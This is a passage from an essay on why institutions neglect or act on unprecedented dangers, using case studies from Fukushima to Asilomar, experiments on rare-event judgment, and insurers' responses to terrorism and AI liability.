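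After an earthquake in 2007 affected another of its plants, TEPCO gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-suppression system that could also inject water into the reactors. But it responded to the tsunami hazard, which it knew only from calculations, by commissioning more studies. The National Research Council committee found the lack of urgency about tsunamis "puzzling". A new harbour wall would have been a large project, but TEPCO could also have sealed doorways or put backup equipment on higher ground. The committee cautioned that even these measures might not have been enough.

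British officials planning for a pandemic had, if anything, more precedents to draw on. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the official Covid inquiry, lists repeated influenza pandemics since 1918 and two recent outbreaks of dangerous coronaviruses. SARS killed 774 of the 8,096 people known to have caught it in 2002 and 2003, and MERS, which appeared in 2012, killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. The "Russian flu" of 1889 may also have been caused by a coronavirus. Pandemics larger than Covid-19 had therefore happened before, but every confirmed coronavirus outbreak had been smaller.

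The British government's risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 contained two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people and a new disease other than influenza would kill 200. By June 2023 the official count of deaths involving Covid-19 had passed 225,000, more than 1,000 times the lower figure but a little over a quarter of the higher one. The planners had therefore imagined a pandemic far deadlier than Covid-19, which is nearly the reverse of the failure of imagination that the 9/11 Commission diagnosed.

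Nobody planned to contain a disease that caused mass infection. The influenza planners assumed mass infection and prepared to cope with the sick and the dead, while the planners for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would contain an outbreak. So no one built a system that could trace contacts across the whole country. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, later called the assumption that a pandemic could not be stopped a failure of "doctrine". The low figure in the risk assessment was based on SARS alone. The expert committee behind the figure had thought a SARS-like outbreak likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The risk assessment still treated a SARS-like outbreak as the worst case.

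Hallett rejected the claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation, and called the missing scenario a fundamental error. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, answered that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Her answer has some merit, and Hallett accepted that nobody could expect full readiness for an unknown pathogen on this scale. But a staff shortage does not explain the government's confidence in its preparations. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that a government review had praised the country's "world-leading capabilities" only a year earlier.

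### Asilomar and the ozone layer

Molecular biologists in the 1970s did much more about a danger for which they had much weaker evidence. They were learning to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described an experiment the group had planned at a workshop in New York State. It involved SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and the hybrid DNA might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard about the plan, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), Berg consulted his colleagues and put off that part of the work.

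Two years later a new enzyme had made splicing easy, and scientists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a worldwide voluntary pause on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Scientists everywhere complied. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume under strict rules, with only four or five opposed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, adopted the rules for its laboratories within a day and issued full guidelines in July 1976, five years after Pollack's call.

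When biologists met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, no recombinant organism had harmed anyone. Grace (2015) studied the episode in *The Asilomar Conference* as a possible model for work on AI risk, and points out that the danger was not wholly new, since biologists knew about laboratory infections and the damage that introduced species can do. They also had some reassuring evidence, because several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 and nobody had found a change in their cancer rates. Much of the debate was speculation on both sides. The biologist Sydney Brenner asked the room whether anyone believed the work could be done with "absolutely no hazard". His question put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead, whereas at TEPCO it fell on those who wanted to build defences.

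The rules on recombinant DNA delayed research. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes progress as slowing only "briefly". That is fair for the field as a whole, but Fredrickson notes that the NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, and some researchers had to wait for scarce high-security laboratories. The rules were easier to bear because of "biological containment", an approach Brenner was enthusiastic about. Biologists bred bacteria so feeble that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, which let them do more of the work without elaborate buildings.

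The scientists at Asilomar also had self-interested reasons to act, since lawyers had warned them about liability and government regulation the night before the final vote. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six roughly comparable cases of self-restraint. It associates them with small fields, obvious risks, support from respected scientists and the threat of government action, most of which were present at Asilomar.

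The ozone case involved far more people and an industry with a great deal to lose. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were so stable that they would drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Western Oregon University's *International Agreements on CFC Usage* notes that nobody had yet measured any depletion.

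The first limits came quickly. Oregon and two American cities acted against CFC sprays, and the manufacturer SC Johnson broke with the rest of its industry and advertised ozone-safe products. The federal ban dates from 17 March 1978, less than four years after the warning, according to EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States*. Canada and Sweden also banned the sprays. Aerosols accounted for about half of the world's CFC use in 1974, so this was a serious step, but it was also cheap. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the alternatives for sprays cost so much less that the Mexican industry switched on its own initiative.

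Progress then stalled, which Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* attributes to industry lobbying, a hostile Reagan administration and scientific forecasts of ozone loss that kept rising and falling. In March 1985 negotiators agreed the Vienna Convention, which committed countries to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs and named them only in an annex. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned drastically every spring since at least 1981. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, the first treaty to restrict CFCs, and they tightened it repeatedly from 1990.

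The ozone hole was a warning shot, a limited harmful event that shows a larger danger is possible, and the binding treaty came after it. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the hole had not driven the talks, because scientists had not yet established its cause. The price of a remedy had also become clearer. In 1987 an international team of experts estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which then sold for less than $2 a kilogram. Public alarm probably mattered more in the 1970s, when shoppers boycotted aerosol sprays, since Dialogue Earth notes that newspapers published very little on ozone between 1977 and 1985.

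Even here, scientists partly failed to imagine the danger. Theorists had expected the ozone layer to thin gradually, and nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica. Andersen and colleagues recount that several Antarctic stations recorded a drop in ozone of about 20% in 1981, but their scientists neither published the results nor checked with one another. When Japanese researchers did publish, they missed the significance. The early bans still worked because they dealt with the general hazard, so regulators did not need to know where the damage would first appear.

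### Year 2000 repairs and asteroid defence

Engineers knew exactly how the Year 2000 problem would arise. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or shut down a process. The American computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but few people paid attention. The consultant Peter de Jager reached a larger audience in 1993 with an article called "Doomsday 2000". Most large organisations began serious repairs only in the second half of the 1990s, and President Clinton did not set up a national coordinating council until February 1998. Estimates of the worldwide cost ran from $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States.

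The Y2K bug had never caused a simultaneous worldwide failure, but it had caused small ones. In the mid-1990s a grocery in Michigan found that its cash registers crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000, and it sued the supplier. Engineers could also set a test system's clock forward and see what broke. This let them in effect produce a precedent whenever a manager doubted them, which TEPCO's analysts could not do.

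Asteroid impacts have precedents, but most are very old. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. In 1908 an object from space flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest, but nobody has confirmed that an asteroid has ever killed a person. Geologists can estimate from craters how often impacts occur, so the danger is without precedent only in recorded experience.

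In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study a programme to search for near-Earth asteroids. The scientists who designed one called it Spaceguard, after a fictional system in a 1973 novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Money was scarce until after July 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal around 2011. For much of that time it spent only about $4 million a year. Congress also told NASA to find 90% of those above 140 metres by 2020, a target it missed by a wide margin.

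A smaller asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's budget for work on asteroid threats roughly doubled the next year. In September 2022, in a mission that cost about $325 million, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened the time it takes to orbit its larger companion by about half an hour. As with ozone, people began to act on theory and did more after they had seen something happen.

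### Which conditions go with action?

| Case | Had it happened anywhere? | Had someone described it? | Did anyone act beforehand? | What did action cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima tsunami | Yes, on the same coast in 869 | Yes, including TEPCO's analysts in 2008 | Only against much smaller waves | Modest for sealed doors and higher generators, large for a new harbour wall |
| Covid-19 in Britain | Pandemics yes; coronavirus outbreaks for certain only on a smaller scale | Yes, in general terms | Yes, but for influenza | Staff time for more scenarios, plus a tracing system nobody had priced |
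| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes, from 1971 | Yes, from 1974 | Months of paused experiments, then years of strict rules |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | No, until the Antarctic hole | Yes, from 1974 | Yes for sprays; binding treaty only after the hole | Little or nothing for sprays, more for other uses |
| Year 2000 failures | Only on a small scale | Yes, from 1971 | Yes, mostly after 1995 | $300–600 billion worldwide |
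| Asteroid impact | Yes, but with no confirmed deaths | Yes, by scientists and novelists | Yes, in earnest from 1998 | A few million dollars a year at first, then about $325 million for the deflection test |

Contrary to the simple theory, people acted on recombinant DNA and CFCs without any precedent, while the two neglected dangers had some of the best precedents in the table. People therefore do not need a precedent to act on a danger, and they may ignore an old one. TEPCO's different treatment of earthquakes and tsunamis suggests that recent experience may matter more than whether the event has ever happened.

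Somebody had described the danger in all six cases, so picturing it was seldom the obstacle. Whether there was a cheap remedy seems to have mattered more. The best evidence is the ozone case, where sprays and refrigerators used the same family of chemicals and the scientific case against both was the same. American companies gave up CFC sprays within a few years, while makers of refrigerators and air conditioners, who had no cheap substitute, disputed the science into the late 1980s. But a cheap remedy isn't always enough, since TEPCO didn't seal its doors even though doing so would have been cheap. Nor is it necessary, since the Year 2000 repairs were made despite being enormously expensive.

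The Year 2000 problem instead had a deadline that nobody could postpone. Even so, organisations wasted most of the 25 years after Bemer's warning and did nearly all the work in the last five. TEPCO had no such deadline and could always wait for another study.

Being able to demonstrate the mechanism helped prompt action on computers and, to a lesser degree, on ozone, but the biologists at Asilomar acted on a mechanism they could barely specify. In TEPCO's case, everyone already agreed that a tsunami could flood a generator, but the company doubted whether a large enough earthquake could start nearby, so there was no agreement on how likely the danger was.

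Having a body in charge only partly explains why a society acts on such a danger, since Japan had a nuclear regulator and Britain had a secretariat for emergencies. The main differences at the NIH were that it could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules and that the scientists bound by the rules had largely written them.

### Averted disasters and false alarms

Six cases can't establish much, especially famous ones chosen by hand. The largest gap is the warnings that people ignored without harm, which leave little trace and which nobody investigates. There may be many of them, and omitting them makes ignoring warnings look more dangerous than it usually is. Early action can also respond to a mistaken fear. Before anyone worried about CFCs, scientists warned that exhaust from supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. Mégie writes in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*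 that this threat later proved scientifically unfounded. In the early 1970s, it would have been hard to know which of the two warnings was mistaken.

When people act against a danger and nothing happens, it is hard to tell whether they averted it or it never existed. Very little went wrong when computer dates rolled over to 1 January 2000. An American spy satellite system lost some of its processing for a few days, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield sent more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of Down's syndrome. Many people concluded that the Y2K problem had been a hoax or a windfall for consultants.

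The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever the Year 2000 bug broke. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had spent much less than the United States, Britain or Australia, yet they also had few failures, as did many small firms and schools that had done almost nothing. Engineers who had worked on the bug replied that they had found real faults in important systems and fixed them in time. They said the late starters relied less on computers and benefited from corrected software that others had already paid for.

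Both sides are probably right about different systems. The comparison between countries is good evidence that much of the later spending achieved little, since a school can survive a week of faulty records. But it is weak evidence about banks, power grids and telephone networks, because owners in almost every rich country repaired them, leaving no large unrepaired group for comparison. Waiting for a failure is also a poor plan where the first one might be hard to reverse.

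Asilomar allows a better test because the NIH relaxed its rules in stages and biologists could watch what happened. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995), who had both organised the conference, knew of no documented harm to public health from millions of experiments, by then mostly unregulated. They accepted that the colleagues who had seen no risk were correct. The pause was still defensible, since nobody could have shown this in 1974 and four years of restrictions was a fairly small burden for finding out.

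## Do people discount dangers they have not experienced?

TEPCO did more about earthquakes, which it had experienced, than about a tsunami it knew only from calculations. Experiments on how people learn about risk suggest this pattern is common. People who judge by what they have seen for themselves tend to give rare dangers too little weight, while those who read about a rare danger and its odds often give it too much. The second finding is evidence against the idea that people ignore every danger without precedent.

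### How easily examples come to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In their best-known test, they asked whether letters such as R appear more often in first or third place in English words. R is more common in third place, but most people chose first, probably because words that begin with R are much easier to recall. FORRT's *Availability*, a page in a database of replications, records a successful replication in 2016 with about 2,900 people.

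The evidence that ease of recall explains the result is more mixed than the evidence for the result itself. In a common version of the experiment, people list either a few or many examples of something before judging how common it is. Those who list a few, which is easy, often give higher estimates than those who struggle to list many. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled hundreds of such results and estimated that the feeling of ease accounts for a third to a half of the effect.

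Judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, known as the availability heuristic, is usually sensible because common things are easier to recall. It works badly for a danger that has never happened, because there are no examples to remember. Someone relying on memory will put the chance near zero whether it is really one in a million or one in twenty. This gives a psychological basis for Schelling's complaint that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. But Tversky and Kahneman also thought that people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can imagine it. A vivid scenario can then substitute for a missing memory, so availability predicts neglect only of new dangers that are hard to picture.

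### The tragedy of the uncommons

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) makes the fullest argument that societies neglect rare catastrophes. Jonathan Wiener is a law professor at Duke University who, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, worked on environmental policy under the first President Bush and President Clinton. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because each of them gains by using more of it. Societies often learn to manage a commons because they can watch a fishery shrink and change the rules, but they may have no such chance with a rare catastrophe. Wiener had used the phrase in *Book Reviews* (2005) while discussing *Catastrophe* by Richard Posner, the judge who doubted that better analysis could have prevented 9/11. In that book, Posner argued for spending much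 more on dangers such as asteroids and engineered germs.

Wiener names three causes of neglect. One is unavailability, which is the availability heuristic applied to events that nobody remembers.

Mass numbing is the tendency for concern not to grow in line with the number of victims. In a 1997 experiment, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that students valued saving 4,500 refugees more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. This is good evidence that people do not simply count lives, but weaker evidence that they would neglect a catastrophe that killed everyone, because the students seem to have responded to the proportion saved, and human extinction puts the whole population at stake.

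The last cause is weak deterrence. Companies take care partly because a court can make them pay for the harm they do, but a court cannot take more than a company has. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $10 million, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts or killed the claimants, the firm would pay nothing. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about AI, noting that nobody could sue over human extinction. To address this, the Institute for Law & AI proposes awarding punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster.

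Unlike the other two causes, weak deterrence does not depend on misjudgment. The firm's managers might estimate the danger perfectly and still do too little about it. In the terms used for the 9/11 warnings, unavailability is mainly a failure to picture or believe a danger. Weak deterrence is a failure to act, so better scenarios would do little to correct it.

Wiener also argues that the case for precaution is strongest when people cannot learn from experience, rather than whenever they are uncertain. Gradually loosening the recombinant DNA rules worked because biologists could expect to survive a mistake and learn from it. The same method would fail if no one survived the first serious mistake.

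Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public worries more than experts about familiar, frightening risks. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show who is right. People who think a catastrophe is likely are more inclined to study it, so specialists might be more worried even if the danger were small. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* mentions two surveys in which a slight majority did not expect humanity ever to go extinct, and most of the others expected it to take at least 500 years. Those answers fit Wiener's theory, but people might also give them if they had correctly judged the risk over any period they cared about.

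### Told the odds or left to sample

The most direct experimental evidence comes from choices between gambles. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, a 2004 paper by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, compared people who read the odds with people who had to find them out. Each of 100 students at the Technion in Haifa faced three of six problems, and each problem was a choice between two options. Half of the students read every possible outcome and its probability. The others saw two buttons on a screen, and each press showed them one outcome drawn at random from the option behind it. They could press as often as they liked, for free, before choosing an option to play for real money. Each problem had 25 students from each group.

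One problem resembles a decision about whether to prepare for a disaster. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better, since the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of the samplers. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Every difference was in the direction that would be expected if readers gave the rare outcome too much weight and samplers gave it too little.

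Most samplers looked only briefly, with a median of 15 presses per problem across both buttons. In a problem that offered a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the 32. Their choices depended heavily on what they happened to see. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

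If an event has probability *p* on each of *n* independent occasions, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An official with a 30-year career has about a 74% chance of never experiencing a once-in-a-century disaster while in office. An engineer who works for 40 years has a 96% chance of never seeing a tsunami that comes once in 1,000 years. Most people who rely on their own careers will therefore conclude that such things do not happen, and most of them will retire without learning that they were wrong.

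Hertwig and colleagues also found that later draws mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so even someone who has experienced one may come to discount it.

People give rare events more weight when they read the odds than when they learn them by sampling, a difference called the description-experience gap. The experiment probably exaggerated this gap, since it was a single study of 100 students playing for cents. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points by the simplest measure. By the same measure, the gap was about 20 points when people chose between a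 gamble and a certain outcome, and nearly vanished when both options were gambles. Preparing for a disaster is more like the first kind of choice, because it usually means accepting a certain cost now to avoid an uncertain loss later.

The main cause was again that people sampled too little. In 36% of trials they never saw one or more of the possible outcomes. But when Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials in which the frequencies people saw closely matched the true odds, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. This suggests that something besides missing information contributes to the gap, although nobody has established what.

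Economists have since questioned whether people underweight rare events at all. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) tested four possible causes of the gap in one experiment: biased samples, dislike of unknown odds, the form in which people receive the odds, and faulty memory. Only biased samples produced a significant gap on their own. When they fitted a model of how people weigh probabilities, they found that people who had seen a representative sample still gave rare events too much weight, much like people who had read the odds. They also cite earlier studies in which the gap was reversed, and people who sampled seemed to overweight rare events more than people who read the odds.

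Better information should help a good deal if people neglect rare events mainly because the events are missing from their samples, but even a full historical record will not make people prepare if they discount rare events after seeing how often they really occur. The evidence favours the first explanation, though it does not rule out some of the second. The first also fits TEPCO's earthquake zones from the previous section, where a longer or wider record would have included much larger earthquakes. However, no record can include a danger that has never occurred anywhere. These experiments also counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and 20% is far above the chance of a major catastrophe in a given year.

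### Imagining an event and leaving it off the list

If people judge likelihood partly by how easily they can imagine an event, picturing one that has not happened should make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this before the 1976 American presidential election. He asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference, so picturing it seems to have been enough.

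In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found that imagining a danger can make it seem less likely. They told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease. Those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought it less likely than students who had only read the description, apparently because they took their difficulty in picturing the illness as a sign that they would not get it.

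Asking officials to imagine a strange danger may lower their estimate of its likelihood unless the warning is concrete. In the summer of 2001, Tenet and Clarke could say that something very big was coming but not what it would look like. Novels and films have already given people images of some dangers, such as rogue AI, though the real danger may look different.

There is less evidence for these effects of imagining than for the letter R effect. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a list of studies from the journal that published Carroll's paper, does not include it, though that may just be because nobody has added it. In a related 1982 study, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that Arizona householders whom they had asked to imagine using cable television were more than twice as likely to subscribe later as those who had only heard about its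 benefits. The result is useful because people spent their own money, but imagining something they may want might work differently from imagining a disaster.

People also fail to notice what is missing from a list of possible failures that someone else has drawn up. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of fault trees, diagrams engineers use to show how a system can fail. They gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system and so on, and one for "all other problems". Then they removed several main branches. Anyone who noticed should have moved the missing probability into "all other problems". In one version that branch should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but students raised it only to 14%. Experienced mechanics did better but still fell well short.

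The abstract of *Fault trees* describes people as "quite insensitive" to what had been left out of a fault tree. Splitting one branch into two also made the problem it covered seem more important. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) again found the main result, that people underestimated the "all other" branch. They attributed this largely to availability and partly to confusion over which causes belonged in which branch.

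The fault-tree study is probably more relevant to institutions than the experiments with gambles are, because officials usually work from a list of threats compiled by someone else. Someone reading Britain's 2019 risk assessment, for example, could not easily see that it had no entry for a large coronavirus pandemic. Adding the missing threat would help, but reminding officials that the list is incomplete would not help much, judging by how little the students and mechanics raised their estimates for "all other problems".

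### Terrorism insurance before and after 2001

Insurers offer a harder test, because they employ people to judge risks and lose money when they misjudge them. Before September 2001, American commercial property policies generally covered terrorism without mentioning it or charging separately for it, even though the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center had cost insurers about half a billion dollars. In Britain, reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had stopped covering terrorism after Irish Republican bombs in the City of London, and in 1993 the British government had to back a special pool. Many of the same European reinsurers went on covering terrorism in the United States at no extra charge, so the London bombings were evidently not enough to change how the industry priced insurance for buildings in New York.

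The September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owned a large reinsurer, told his shareholders that the industry had based its prices on past losses when it should have asked how much it stood to lose. He added that he had seen the danger beforehand and done nothing about it. He said this after the event, but it does him no credit, which makes it more believable than most such accounts. As he tells it, he failed to act on a danger he had imagined and, to some degree, believed in.

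Reinsurers then withdrew, and by early 2002 regulators in 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Where cover was still available, prices rose sharply. O'Hare airport in Chicago had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year, about 276 times the earlier rate per dollar insured. The new premium would equal the expected loss if terrorists caused $150 million of insured damage about once every 22 years.

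Premiums depend on more than how likely insurers think an attack is, so the rise in price does not by itself show that they had neglected the risk before or panicked afterwards. Insurers had lost capital, could no longer pass the risk on to reinsurers, and had no reliable way to estimate the chance of another attack. They also feared that one attack could bring claims on property, life and workers' compensation policies at once. Some increase was clearly right, since they had charged nothing to cover most buildings against attack, but nobody knows how large it should have been.

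In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover. Once an insurer's losses passed a deductible, the government would pay 90% of the rest, subject to an overall annual limit of $100 billion. The Treasury charged insurers nothing in advance for this protection. Congress meant the programme to last three years but has renewed it repeatedly, and the Treasury now has insurers estimate each year what they would lose in a hypothetical attack. Because private insurers still do not bear the full cost of the largest attacks, they have never had to settle on a price for covering them in full.

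Demand for terrorism insurance rose over time instead of falling as memories faded. According to the insurance broker Marsh, about a quarter of large American firms bought it in 2003 and nearly 60% did in 2005, although no comparable attack had happened in between. Cover had become cheaper and easier to obtain and, as with CFC sprays, cost seems to have mattered at least as much as fear.

### Homeowners after a flood

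Floods show more clearly how experience changes behaviour, because they are frequent enough to study and the US government sets the insurance premiums. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher compared flood-insurance purchases across thousands of American communities before and after large floods. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, although the local risk and the price of insurance had barely changed. It then fell back over roughly nine years.

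A flood carries some information, so a homeowner might reasonably raise their estimate of the risk after one, but they should then keep the new estimate until there is some reason to lower it. Gallagher found that the pattern fitted a model in which people learn from floods but forget older ones, or never knew about them. New residents who had not seen the last flood would produce much the same effect. Some of the rise in insurance may also reflect federal disaster aid, which can require recipients to insure.

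Gallagher also found that in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, flood insurance purchases rose by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. People can therefore learn from news coverage, though they seem to learn less from it than from a flood where they live. A similar difference may help explain why American insurers learned so little from the bombings in London.

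Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, cite a study of about 1,300 settlements and their history of major floods. After a flood, people moved to safer ground, but by the second generation they were moving back towards the river.

### Insurers and AI

Insurers have treated AI differently from terrorism. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, drew up optional exclusions for losses from generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further and prepared an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which applied to nearly any use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans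 to apply them yet.

No AI failure had by then cost insurers nearly as much as a hurricane. The best-known claims were small. A Canadian tribunal, for example, ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger several hundred dollars because its chatbot had misinformed him about fares. Insurers worried mainly about many losses at once, because thousands of companies may rely on the same model and one fault could produce thousands of claims. Buffett said the industry should have approached terrorism in this way, by asking how much it could lose rather than how much it had lost so far.

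At least one industry, insurance, has therefore taken precautions against a kind of loss it had hardly experienced. This example shouldn't be given too much weight, because insurers had a fairly close precedent in computer attacks. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that had not clearly excluded such an attack. The industry spent the following years rewriting its contracts, so it had learned from experience to look for risks that old policies covered by accident. Excluding AI losses also costs an insurer only some premium, while its customers keep the risk and the AI system becomes no safer.

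Other insurers have chosen to cover AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to back policies for chatbot errors in 2025. Insurers can be expected to disagree when nobody has a long record of losses from which to calculate a price. These policies concern defamation, bad advice and faulty software. They are weak evidence of how insurers rate a catastrophic AI scenario, because an insurer has no need to exclude a disaster that would leave nobody able to claim.

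### Dangers known only by description

People do sometimes fear a rare danger more than they should. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes, and they severely overestimated the rare ones (Yudkowsky, 2008). This may partly be a statistical artefact, because people who make large errors tend to guess too high for very small numbers and too low for very large ones. But the errors also followed news coverage, with dramatic deaths seeming more common than quiet ones.

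People may even offer more to insure against one vividly described danger than against all dangers combined. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for life insurance on a flight. On average they offered about $14 for a policy that covered only terrorism and about $12 for one that covered death from any cause, including terrorism. The exercise was small and hypothetical, but naming terrorism was apparently enough to make people want cover. At the time, eight years before 9/11, commercial property policies did not mention terrorism, and insurers charged nothing for the risk.

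Still, people may not take a rare danger seriously even when it is described to them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, asked what makes people protect themselves against rare, severe losses. In insurance experiments published by Slovic and others in 1977, people knew the odds but bought more cover against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, even when the average loss was the same. Gary McClelland and colleagues found in 1993 that people facing a 1% chance of a loss split into two groups, and some offered nothing for insurance while others offered several times what it was worth. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026), in *High impact low probability events*, a review of 109 papers, report that people either overestimate such events or dismiss them entirely. People can therefore overweight a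 rare danger on average even when a large group of them have decided it is not worth thinking about.

Whether people discount a rare danger depends largely on whether they have read about it or are judging from their own experience. Hertwig and Wulff compare a parent and a doctor considering the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The parent may read that it causes seizures in as few as 2 of every 10,000 children and be alarmed. A doctor would have to give about 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing one such seizure, so most doctors who go by their own practice will be calm. In this case the doctor's calm leads to the better decision. But the same reliance on experience leaves nearly 800,000 people living in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944, despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to move.

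People who live near Vesuvius have been told about the danger, but they have also lived for decades without an eruption. People who hear about a threat without precedent are usually in a similar position, since they can read about it but it has never happened in their lives. Hertwig and Wulff conclude that when experience conflicts with a description, experience often prevails, and people sometimes disregard the description altogether. People are more likely to heed a warning if it comes before they are used to being safe. This may be one reason the biologists at Asilomar acted as they did, since they heard the objections when hardly anyone had yet done the experiments. By contrast, TEPCO had been running Fukushima Daiichi for more than 35 years when its analysts estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres.

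The laboratory experiments are less informative about how people respond when the odds themselves are in doubt. The students in Haifa read that they had a 10% chance of losing 32 points and had no reason to doubt it. With an unprecedented threat, experts may disagree about the probability by a factor of 1,000, and people have to decide whether to believe any of the estimates.

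## What does the lack of a precedent say about probability?

People often take comfort when a danger has never happened, and they are partly right to, because if it were likely in any given year, it would probably have happened by now. The longer they have been exposed to it, the more comfort they can take, and two simple formulas can be used to calculate how much.

### What a clean record can show

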